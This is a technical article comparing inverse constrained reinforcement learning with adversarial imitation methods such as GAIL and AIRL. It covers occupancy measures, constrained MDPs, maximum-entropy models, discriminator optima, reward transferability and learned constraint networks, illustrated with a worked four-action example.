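# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning compared with adversarial imitation learning

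## The problem: an expert, a known reward and an unknown constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a group of machine-learning methods that use the recorded behaviour of a competent agent, the *expert*, to infer what it avoids. Adversarial imitation learning methods train a new agent to behave like the expert. Both start from demonstrations, which are sequences of situations and the expert's actions in them. Both train a second agent, the *learner*, usually in a simulator, and use a neural network to compare its behaviour with the expert's. In ICRL, the designer also specifies the task as a reward, and the method looks only for the prohibitions missing from it.

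Such prohibitions are easy to leave out. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Someone who asks a friend to make toast does not add that the plates should stay whole, and an engineer who programs a robot to make toast may forget to specify it.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) illustrate the inference with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Two bridges lead to a goal, and an agent earns more the sooner it arrives, so the lower bridge looks better because its route is shorter. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the lion is missing from the simulator. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. An agent trained in the simulator on the reward alone takes the lower one, and would be eaten if it did so in the real world. A learner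 that compares the two routes can notice that the expert gave up some reward and conclude that something rules out the lower bridge, without knowing about the lion.

The conclusion depends on knowing the reward. An observer who doesn't know what the expert wants could equally suppose that the expert crosses by the upper bridge because that bridge is attractive. If the observer knows that the expert would rather have arrived sooner, the detour is evidence of a prohibition.

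### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory either ends at a fixed horizon T or continues indefinitely, in which case a discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight.

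Kim and colleagues write the value of a policy under any function f of states and actions as

J(π, f) = E[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation runs over trajectories that π produces. In the discounted version a factor γᵗ multiplies each term. The notation is handy because f can be the task reward, a cost, or the output of a network, and J(π, r) is then simply the ordinary return.

A second way to describe a policy is by where it spends its time. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define the occupancy measure of π as

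ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

which is the discounted count of visits to each state-action pair. The return is then a weighted sum, J(π, f) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) f(s, a), and so it is linear in ρ_π whatever f may be. A known result, which Ho and Ermon restate, makes the correspondence exact: each valid occupancy measure belongs to one stationary policy only, and dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over actions in the state s gives that policy back. Two agents with equal occupancy measures therefore earn equal returns under every possible reward. This is why an imitation method can aim at the expert's occupancy measure without knowing what the expert was after.

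### Adding a constraint

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget α. The agent must now

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ α.

With non-negative costs, a budget of zero gives a hard constraint, under which the policy may never visit a pair whose cost is above zero. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. If stepping onto the lower bridge costs 1 and the undiscounted budget is 0.05, the agent may cross there once in twenty runs on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint allows even very costly pairs if the agent reaches them rarely enough. A designer probably does not want this for safety rules like the one in the lion example.

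Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a hard constraint as a set C of forbidden state-action pairs and delete the corresponding actions from the MDP. If C removes every action in some state of a deterministic environment, they also forbid each action that leads to that state, and they repeat this step until nothing changes.

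Solvers for constrained problems usually work with the Lagrangian, which replaces the budget by a price. The problem becomes

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J(π, r) + λ (J(π, c) − α).

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λα is constant, so training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward r − λc. Kim and colleagues start from λ = 0, train a policy on r − λc and measure its cost. If the cost exceeds the limit α, they raise λ in proportion to the excess. If the cost is below α, they lower λ, though never below zero. They then repeat the process with the new λ. At any moment of training, the constrained learner is therefore maximising a reward that includes the constraint as a term, which is part of why ICRL is hard to distinguish from related methods.

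### Three tasks that begin from the same demonstrations

Imitation learning seeks a policy. In Ho and Ermon's version, the learner has sample trajectories from the expert and can act in the environment, but it receives no reward signal and cannot ask the expert for more data. The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which fits π(a|s) to the recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning. Small mistakes then lead the learner into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. The method also tends to need a lot of data.

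*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The answer is never unique, since even a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. A method therefore needs another principle for choosing among the candidates. Researchers often use IRL for imitation, by recovering a reward and then training on it, but the two goals are different. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

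ICRL takes the reward as given and seeks a constraint. The method receives the demonstrations, the MDP without its constraint and a *nominal* reward r, and it returns a cost function or a forbidden set under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. Two arguments support the assumption that r is known. First, Anwar and colleagues observe that most reward functions fit the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first half is often quite easy to write down. Second, many combinations of a reward and a constraint explain the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues note, and fixing the reward rules out many of them.

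The reward is sometimes estimated rather than known. In an experiment on how people walk around an obstacle on the floor, Scobee and Sastry had no reward, so they first used IRL to learn a distance-based one from recordings of people crossing the empty space. They took this as the nominal reward and then inferred the obstacle from the paths of 16 volunteers. The method detected a central obstacle but also inferred three spurious forbidden cells. When the nominal reward comes from a model or a guess, the method can only account for errors in that reward through the constraint.

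Fixing the reward does not make the constraint unique either. In the simplest case, given by Kim and colleagues, two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits. At the extreme, a method may forbid everything that the demonstrations do not contain, which fits the data perfectly but is useless for almost any other purpose.

### A model of an imperfect expert

Real experts sometimes make suboptimal choices. If a driver takes the second-best route one morning, the best route may still have been open. To infer constraints from such choices, a method needs a model of how often an expert picks a worse option when the better one is allowed.

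Most work on ICRL takes its model from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers around Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described each route by its features, such as miles of each type of road and number of turns. Many distributions over routes match the average features of the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that expresses no preference beyond what the match requires. In a deterministic MDP, and in the notation that the later work on constraints uses, the result is

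p(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) · 1(τ) / Z,

where r(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, 1(τ) equals 1 if the trajectory is feasible and 0 if it is not, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all feasible trajectories. The parameter β sets how closely the agent follows the reward. At β = 0 it behaves at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser.

Under this model, trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by exp(β). Some other probabilistic models lack the first property. Ziebart and colleagues compare three routes from A to B that have equal reward, two of which share their first step. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A model that samples one action at a time, with probability proportional to the exponentiated value of what follows, gives the separate route 1/2 and the other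 two 1/4 each.

The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues offer an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Scobee and Sastry accept the same limit for constraint inference and say it can be overcome with maximum *causal* entropy, a later refinement that handles randomness correctly. Ho and Ermon already build on the causal version.

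A hard constraint enters this model only through 1(τ), which it sets to zero for every trajectory that contains a forbidden pair. Removing those trajectories from the sum makes Z smaller but does not change the rewards of the remaining trajectories.

### Four actions, one of them forbidden

A single-decision example illustrates all of this and can be checked by hand. The agent chooses once among four actions with rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. The expert obeys a constraint that forbids the first action. At the start of training, the learner knows the rewards but nothing about the constraint. There are no transitions, so the model is exact and the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities.

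For the learner, Z is e³ + e² + e¹ + e⁰ = 20.086 + 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 31.193. For the expert, Z excludes the first term and is 11.107. Dividing each exponential by the corresponding Z gives the probabilities.

| Action | Reward r | exp(r) | Unconstrained learner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forbidden) | 3 | 20.086 | 0.644 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.237 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.087 | 0.245 |
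| 4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.090 |

The expert's average reward is 1.58 and the learner's is 2.49. The expert gets 0.92 less because it obeys the constraint. This loss corresponds to the longer walk to the upper bridge. The constraint rules out only action 1, but the expert's and learner's probabilities differ for all four actions. The expert never takes action 1, so its probabilities for the other three are all higher than the learner's by the same factor, 31.193 / 11.107 ≈ 2.81. The proportions among actions 2, 3 and 4 are therefore the same for both.

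The Lagrangian replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is 1 for action 1 and 0 for the rest. A learner that follows the same model with this reward approaches the expert's behaviour as λ grows. At λ = 3, the forbidden action is worth no more than action 4, but the learner still picks it about 8% of the time. A budget of 0.01 requires λ of about 5.2. No finite λ meets a budget of zero, because an exponential is never zero, so the penalty matches a hard constraint only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

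The example also shows the size of the ambiguity. There is a 39% chance that the expert never uses action 4 in ten demonstrations. Given such a sample, forbidding action 1 makes the data about 30,000 times more probable than under no constraint, and also forbidding action 4 raises the probability by a further factor of about 2.6. The evidence for the true constraint, on action 1, is much stronger because the expert passed up a high reward by avoiding that action. But a method that only maximises likelihood would also infer the false constraint on action 4.

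The best-known adversarial imitation methods, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), train a discriminator D to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and turn its output into the learner's reward. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) trains a constraint network ζ on pairs from the same two sources and turns its output into a cost, typically 1 − ζ, which counts against a reward supplied by the designer. In both cases, the learner changes its behaviour until its pairs are hard to distinguish from the expert's. The question is what changes when the network's output can only reduce the reward, as in ICRL.

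## The discriminator in GAIL and AIRL

GAIL uses the training scheme of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real photographs. In GAIL, the learner's policy replaces the image generator, and the state-action pairs it visits replace the images. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner. The formulas below define D as the probability that the pair came from the expert, which only swaps D and 1 − D.

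### How GAIL trains the two networks

The discriminator maximises

E_E[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ],

where the first expectation runs over the expert's pairs and the second over the learner's. This is the usual cross-entropy objective for a two-class classifier with its sign reversed. It is high when D is close to 1 on the expert's pairs and close to 0 on the learner's. The policy has the opposite goal and minimises the same expression, sometimes with a bonus for entropy. Since the policy affects only the second term, its task is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward −log(1 − D).

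Each iteration starts by running the current policy to collect trajectories. The discriminator then takes one gradient step on those trajectories and the expert's. Finally, the policy takes one step on the new reward using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training alternates between the two networks without finishing either before updating the other.

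Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL needed few demonstrations overall but a lot of interaction with the simulated environment, about as much as TRPO needed to train the experts on the true reward.

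### The optimal discriminator

For a fixed policy, the discriminator's objective is a sum over state-action pairs of ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. A sufficiently flexible network can choose D separately for each pair. Setting the derivative ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D) to zero gives

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

D* depends only on the ratio of the two visit counts. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner does, D* is 0.75, whether the pair is common or rare.

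Putting D* back into the objective gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant. In Ho and Ermon's version, this divergence is

JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), with m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2,

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1, the constant is 2 log 2. The divergence is zero only when the two measures are equal. A learner that drives it to zero therefore has the expert's policy, at least in the states that the expert visits.

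In the four-action example, D* is 0 on the forbidden action, which only the untrained learner takes. On each of the three permitted actions, it is 2.81/3.81 = 0.737, because the expert takes each one 2.81 times as often as the untrained learner. The divergence is 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1.39.

Once the learner matches the expert, D* is 1/2 on the three permitted actions. Both probabilities are zero on the forbidden action, so its term in the objective is zero for any value of D, and the optimum leaves D undetermined there. This happens only at an exact match, because the best value of D on the forbidden action is 0 while the learner still has any chance of taking it. But a real discriminator trains on samples. When the learner's recent batches no longer contain the forbidden action, the loss stops pushing D towards 0 there, and its value depends on earlier training and on how the network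 generalises from the other actions.

### GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon reached this algorithm from inverse reinforcement learning. They start with a problem that looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than every other policy:

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_E[c].

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy and ψ is a regulariser, a convex function that makes some cost functions less acceptable than others. They prove that solving this problem and then training a policy on the resulting cost gives the same policy as minimising

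ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ψ*(x) is the largest value of Σ x·c − ψ(c) over all cost functions c. The choice of regulariser is therefore a choice of how to measure the distance between two occupancy measures.

If ψ is constant, the policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, and the cost of each state-action pair is the Lagrange multiplier on that pair's equality constraint. Exact matching is impractical with finite demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every pair missing from them. If ψ limits costs to weighted sums of a few features, the formula yields earlier apprenticeship-learning algorithms that match average features, including Abbeel and Ng's.

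GAIL uses a regulariser between these extremes. It is the expert's average of g(c), with

g(c) = −c − log(1 − exp(c)) for c < 0,

and it is infinite if any cost is zero or positive. To see why this produces a classifier, write the cost as c = log(1 − D). Then g(c) = −log(1 − D) − log D. In the expression above, the two terms in log(1 − D) that average over the expert's pairs cancel. What remains is E_E[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)], the discriminator's objective.

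The derivation allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, which is equivalent to a reward that is positive everywhere. GAIL's network can therefore vary how much reward a state-action pair receives, but it cannot penalize one. An ICRL network that outputs a non-negative cost can penalize pairs but cannot reward them.

### Why the discriminator does not describe the task

Suppose someone saves the discriminator from the start of the example and trains a new learner on it. The reward −log(1 − D) is 0 for the forbidden action and 1.34 for each permitted one. This reward gives the new learner no reason to prefer action 2 to action 4, although the nominal reward of action 2 is higher by 2. The old learner and the expert both preferred action 2 to the same degree, so that preference cancelled in the ratio. Under the maximum-entropy model with β = 1, the new learner takes each permitted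 action about 31% of the time and the forbidden one about 8%, whereas the expert takes action 2 about two-thirds of the time.

A discriminator saved at the end of training is even less useful. It gives a reward of 0.69 for every permitted action and an arbitrary reward for the forbidden one, action 1. If the network outputs more than 1/2 for action 1, the new learner will prefer that action to all the others.

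Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, decided against using GAIL's discriminator as a reward because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 everywhere. Strictly, this holds only for state-action pairs that the expert has some chance of visiting. During training the output is informative, but it compares the expert with the current learner, so it goes out of date when the learner changes. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed this effect over the first 100,000 environment steps, as the learner slowly improved on the current reward and the discriminator's updates repeatedly reopened the gap between learner and expert. They also note that the expert only has to score higher than the learner under each of these intermediate rewards, and need not be optimal under any of them.

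This matters if someone wants to reuse the learned function outside the training environment, but it is not a defect if the goal is a policy for that environment.

### How AIRL puts a reward inside the discriminator

AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, is an attempt to get such a function out of adversarial training. It fixes the form of the discriminator as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) ).

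The learner's probability π(a|s) is already known and can be put straight into the discriminator, so only f has to be learned. The policy then trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π over the learner's actions is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus entropy. This makes f the reward in a maximum-entropy problem of the kind that Ziebart and colleagues used to model the expert.

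Combining this form with the formula for D* shows what f converges to. For any given learner, the best f satisfies

exp(f(s, a)) = π_E(a|s) · d_E(s)/d_π(s),

where d_E and d_π are the state-visit counts of expert and learner. When the two visit states equally often, the last factor is 1 and f is log π_E. The learner's action probabilities have dropped out.

The four-action example has a single state, so f equals log π_E from the start. Its values on actions 2, 3 and 4 are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the nominal rewards 2, 1 and 0 minus 2.41. AIRL therefore keeps the preferences that cancel in GAIL's discriminator. On the forbidden action, f would have to be minus infinity, but a real network can only output a large negative number. Without the nominal reward, we cannot tell from f whether the expert dislikes this action or is not allowed to take it.

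When a task has more than one step, log π_E(a|s) is the *advantage* of the action, which is the action's value, including everything that follows, minus the value of the state. The advantage depends on where actions lead. In a maze, turning left may have a high advantage only because the corridor to the goal is on the left. If the corridor is moved to the right, a new learner trained with the old advantage as its reward will still turn left and hit the wall.

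This is a case of a known ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state and with s′ as the next state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is *potential shaping*. Demonstrations from one environment cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, and a shaped version may give different behaviour when the transitions change. Fu and colleagues respond by splitting f into two networks:

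f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term in h can absorb the shaping, which leaves g to represent the reward. AIRL restricts g to the state alone, so it cannot reward particular actions. "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that in a deterministic environment where the true reward also depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant, and h recovers the value of each state up to a constant. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

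### The transfer claim and its conditions

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition rule in a given set. Their theorem concludes that a learned reward is disentangled for all transition rules if it meets these conditions:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the learned reward also depends only on the state, and makes the expert's policy optimal in the training environment;
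- the training environment is *decomposable*. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them, and every state must be linked to every other.

Fu et al. also prove a converse, that a reward disentangled for all transition rules must depend only on the state. The method therefore excludes any true reward that depends on actions, such as one with a penalty for energy use.

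Their experiments learned a reward in one environment and trained a new policy on it in another. In the maze task, a point has to reach a goal by going around a wall, on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and its two front legs are shrunken and disabled in the test. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
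|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, policy reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked nearly as well as the true one. On the ant, it gave about 41% of the true reward's score. The ant still learned to crawl forward on its hind legs, though, and no other imitation method moved it forward. Comparing the two AIRL rows is more informative because they differ only in whether g may depend on the action. The GAIL row is a weaker test of the discriminator because the GAIL policy had no chance to adapt to the new environment.

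The state-only restriction lowers performance when nothing changes between training and test. On the Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811.2 and GAIL scored 1,642.8.

### Later theory

The proof of the transfer theorem has a weak step. It needs every possible successor of a state to have the same shaping potential, but the equations require only that the *expected* potential of the next state be the same for every action. These conditions are nearly equivalent in a deterministic environment but can differ when transitions are random. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in some environments that satisfy decomposability, the reward still cannot be recovered up to a constant.

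Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy. In the limit as γ approaches 1, they require P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They show that a large random transition matrix meets this condition with high probability. From this they argue that AIRL's poor transfer in some studies comes from the variance of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, not from the framework. They propose learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy and training the new policy with one that reuses old data, and they report significantly better transfer.

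The rank condition does not seem to be sufficient either. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The two states are linked, and P − I has rank 1, as required. But because the actions have no effect, every state-only reward leads to the same policy, and no number of demonstrations could show which state the expert prefers. This example violates Zhang and colleagues' assumption that each state has a single best action, but they say the assumption does not affect their results, and here it does. Their practical advice about algorithms may still be sound, since experiments also support it.

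The two-state environment comes from *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), which adds a second environment where one action has a very small effect. Perfect knowledge of the expert's policy in both environments would identify the reward up to a constant. But the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts almost perfectly, so a finite set of demonstrations may not rule it out. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to leave the good state, a policy trained on the reversed reward performs poorly.

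Several other results extend the claim. For experts that follow the maximum-entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant, even if it is not state-only. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with finite demonstrations, a reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments can transfer to any transition rule, while one learned from a single expert can transfer only to small changes in the rule. Moving the wall in a maze is probably not a small change, so AIRL's success there must be due in large part to the state-only restriction.

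*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a single environment, a change to the reward preserves the optimal behaviour, and so cannot be identified from that behaviour, if and only if it combines potential shaping with changes on state-action pairs that the expert has zero probability of visiting. In this theory, an expert with a finite reward takes every available action with some positive probability, so the unvisited pairs occur only in states it cannot reach. An expert under a hard constraint breaks that assumption because it never takes some physically available actions. Deterministic experts are also a problem because they reveal which action is best but not by how much, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

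### Three rewards from one discriminator

GAIL and AIRL compute the reward from D differently, and a third option is to use log D alone. The table gives all three rewards in the four-action example, for the untrained learner and after it has matched the expert.

| Reward | Sign | Permitted actions, start | Forbidden action, start | Permitted actions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), as in GAIL | positive | 1.34 | 0 | 0.69 |
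| log D | negative | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | either | 1.03 | −∞ | 0 |

All three rewards increase with D, so for a given discriminator they rank state-action pairs in the same order. Their sign makes no difference in a task with one decision, but it matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. The forbidden action receives zero reward under −log(1 − D), and high rewards later in the episode could make up for it, whereas the penalty under log D is unbounded. This makes log D the closest of the three to a constraint. GAIL-Constraint, a common baseline in ICRL experiments, adds a term of this form to the nominal reward.

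Recent work mostly keeps the discriminator as a training signal and changes other parts of the training. Ren and colleagues train the learner on a mixture of its own data and the expert's, so that it spends less time exploring states the expert never visits. Their algorithms needed much less interaction than standard methods on continuous control tasks.

Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, combine a GAIL discriminator with a cost penalty. They consider a delivery vehicle whose sensors report battery level and temperature, but the safe limits on those readings are unknown. The learner's reward is −log(1 − D) minus λ times the measured cost. λ rises while the learner's average cost exceeds the expert's. In theory the penalty is redundant, because a learner with the expert's occupancy measure already has the expert's average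 cost. In their experiments, however, GAIL and other leading imitation methods reproduced cost-constrained behaviour poorly, presumably because training stops short of an exact match. Their setting reverses the assumptions of ICRL, since the cost is known and the discriminator replaces the missing reward.

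## The constraint network and its training signal

The constraint network originated in a search for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most probable, whereas GAIL trains its network as a classifier from the start. Scobee and Sastry carried out this search in small environments where they could list every state and knew every transition. Anwar and colleagues then used the same objective to train a neural network.

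### Greedy search over a list of constraints

In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of N independent demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N under a constraint set C is

p(demonstrations | C) = Z(C)^(−N) ∏ᵢ exp(β r(τᵢ)) 1_C(τᵢ).

As before, 1_C(τ) is 0 for a trajectory that contains a forbidden pair, and Z(C) sums over the permitted trajectories only. A set that forbids any pair in the demonstrations gives them probability zero. For every other set, the product over the demonstrations is the same, so only a smaller Z(C) can raise their probability. The best set therefore removes the most probability from the unconstrained learner's trajectories without removing a demonstration. If it removes a share q, each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − q) times as probable. In the four-action example, forbidding action 1 removes 64% and gives a factor of 2.81.

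With no limit on C, the best set would always be the one that forbids everything missing from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building C from *minimal* constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. In each round, they compute how the learner would behave under the constraints found so far. They then discard any candidate that a demonstration violates and add the one that the largest share of the learner's trajectories would violate.

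Finding the best combination of candidates is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. After i rounds, the greedy method is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best combination of i candidates would remove. This fraction is 75% for two rounds and at least 63% for any number of rounds.

The search stops when a new constraint no longer brings the predicted trajectories much closer to the demonstrated ones, as measured by the KL divergence. Adding a constraint that removes a share q of the current trajectories lowers this divergence by exactly −log(1 − q). With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, the search therefore accepts a constraint only if it removes more than 9.5% of them. In the earlier sample of ten demonstrations, the expert happens never to use action 4. Once action 1 is ruled out, the learner takes action 4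 in 9.0% of cases, so the search stops before wrongly forbidding action 4, which it would have done with a threshold of 0.05.

The same rule misses true constraints on actions that agents would rarely take anyway. In a 9-by-9 grid world, agents had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one true constraint forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. The method did not infer this constraint from 100 demonstrations, because an agent heading for the goal would almost never make that move. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the inferred constraints were false, even though the predictions fitted the demonstrations closely.

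### From a list to a network

A robot with continuous joint angles has no finite list of state-action pairs to try one by one. Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator 1_C(τ) with a network ζ, whose output for each pair lies between 0 and 1. The value for a trajectory is the product over its steps, ζ(τ) = ∏ₜ ζ(sₜ, aₜ), so a single pair with an output near 0 is enough to rule the whole trajectory out. The log-likelihood per demonstration becomes

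L(ζ) = E_E[ β r(τ) + log ζ(τ) ] − log Z(ζ), with Z(ζ) = Σ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories.

The gradient of the first part is E_E[∇log ζ(τ)], because the reward doesn't depend on the network. For the second part, the identity ∇ζ = ζ ∇log ζ gives

∇log Z(ζ) = Σ [ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z(ζ) ] ∇log ζ(τ).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a maximum-entropy learner under the current network follows the trajectory τ. Writing π_ζ for this learner,

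∇L = E_E[ ∇log ζ(τ) ] − E_{π_ζ}[ ∇log ζ(τ) ].

Each pair in a demonstration pushes ζ up, and each pair in the learner's trajectories pushes it down. The nominal reward affects the network only through its effect on those trajectories, since it does not appear in the formula.

The full algorithm alternates between two steps. First, the learner trains on the nominal reward under the constraint defined by the current ζ. Then the network takes up to ten gradient steps on the expert's and the learner's trajectories. The learner does not retrain between these gradient steps, so Anwar and colleagues weight its samples by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one, and stop early if the network has changed so much that the samples are out of date. Unlike the greedy search, the algorithm does not require knowing the transition probabilities.

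### The pull towards 1

The network can also forbid everything missing from the demonstrations. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty δ|1 − ζ(τ)| for each trajectory in the expert's and the learner's data, with δ between 0 and 1. They used 0.5 or 0.6. (The survey by Liu and colleagues prints this term with a plus sign, which would reward the network for forbidding more and is presumably a misprint.)

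A calculation for a one-step problem shows how strong the penalty is. Suppose the expert takes an action with probability ρ_E and the learner with probability ρ_π, the network has a separate output for each action, and the penalty is an average over each of the two samples. The gradient with respect to that output is then

(ρ_E − ρ_π)/ζ + δ(ρ_E + ρ_π).

If the expert takes the action more often than the learner does, both terms are positive and ζ rises to 1. If only the learner takes it, the gradient is ρ_π(δ − 1/ζ), which is always negative because δ is below 1, so ζ falls to 0. If both take it but the learner does so more often, the outcome can depend on the current value of ζ. With δ = 0.5, ζ falls to 0 from any starting value if the learner takes the action more than three times as often as the expert. If the learner takes it only slightly more often, ζ rises to 1 unless it is already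 low.

The penalty therefore protects actions that the expert sometimes takes, but not actions that are missing from the demonstrations by chance. With the ten demonstrations that lack action 4, the network would drive ζ to 0 on action 4 as well as action 1. Once the learner has stopped taking action 4, forbidding it adds no penalty, because the penalty covers only trajectories that the expert or the learner produces. The greedy search avoided this mistake because its threshold depends on how much of the learner's behaviour a constraint would remove.

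Long trajectories also cause a problem. If ζ is 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, the length of the HalfCheetah demonstrations in these experiments, the product ζ(τ) is about 0.00004, so the penalty is almost at its maximum and has almost no gradient. Averaging 1 − ζ over individual steps would avoid this.

Other work replaces the penalty with a probability distribution over ζ. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) has the network output the two parameters of a beta distribution and penalises the distribution's distance from a prior. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces ζ in the likelihood with a low quantile of such a distribution. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method aims for a constraint at least as strict as the true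 one with that confidence. With few demonstrations, the constraint should therefore be strict, and the method can relax it as more arrive.

### A learned reward term that is never positive

The product in the likelihood can also be written as a sum in the exponent:

exp(β r(τ)) · ζ(τ) = exp( β r(τ) + log ζ(τ) ).

This is the maximum-entropy model for an agent with the reward r + (1/β) log ζ. The added term is never positive, since it is 0 where ζ is 1 and goes to minus infinity as ζ approaches 0. The gradient above is also the usual gradient of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, because r is fixed and contributes nothing to it. Inferring a constraint by maximum likelihood is therefore inverse reinforcement learning in which the designer supplies r and the network can only subtract from it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write the trajectory probability in nearly this form,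 with an adjustable weight on log ζ.

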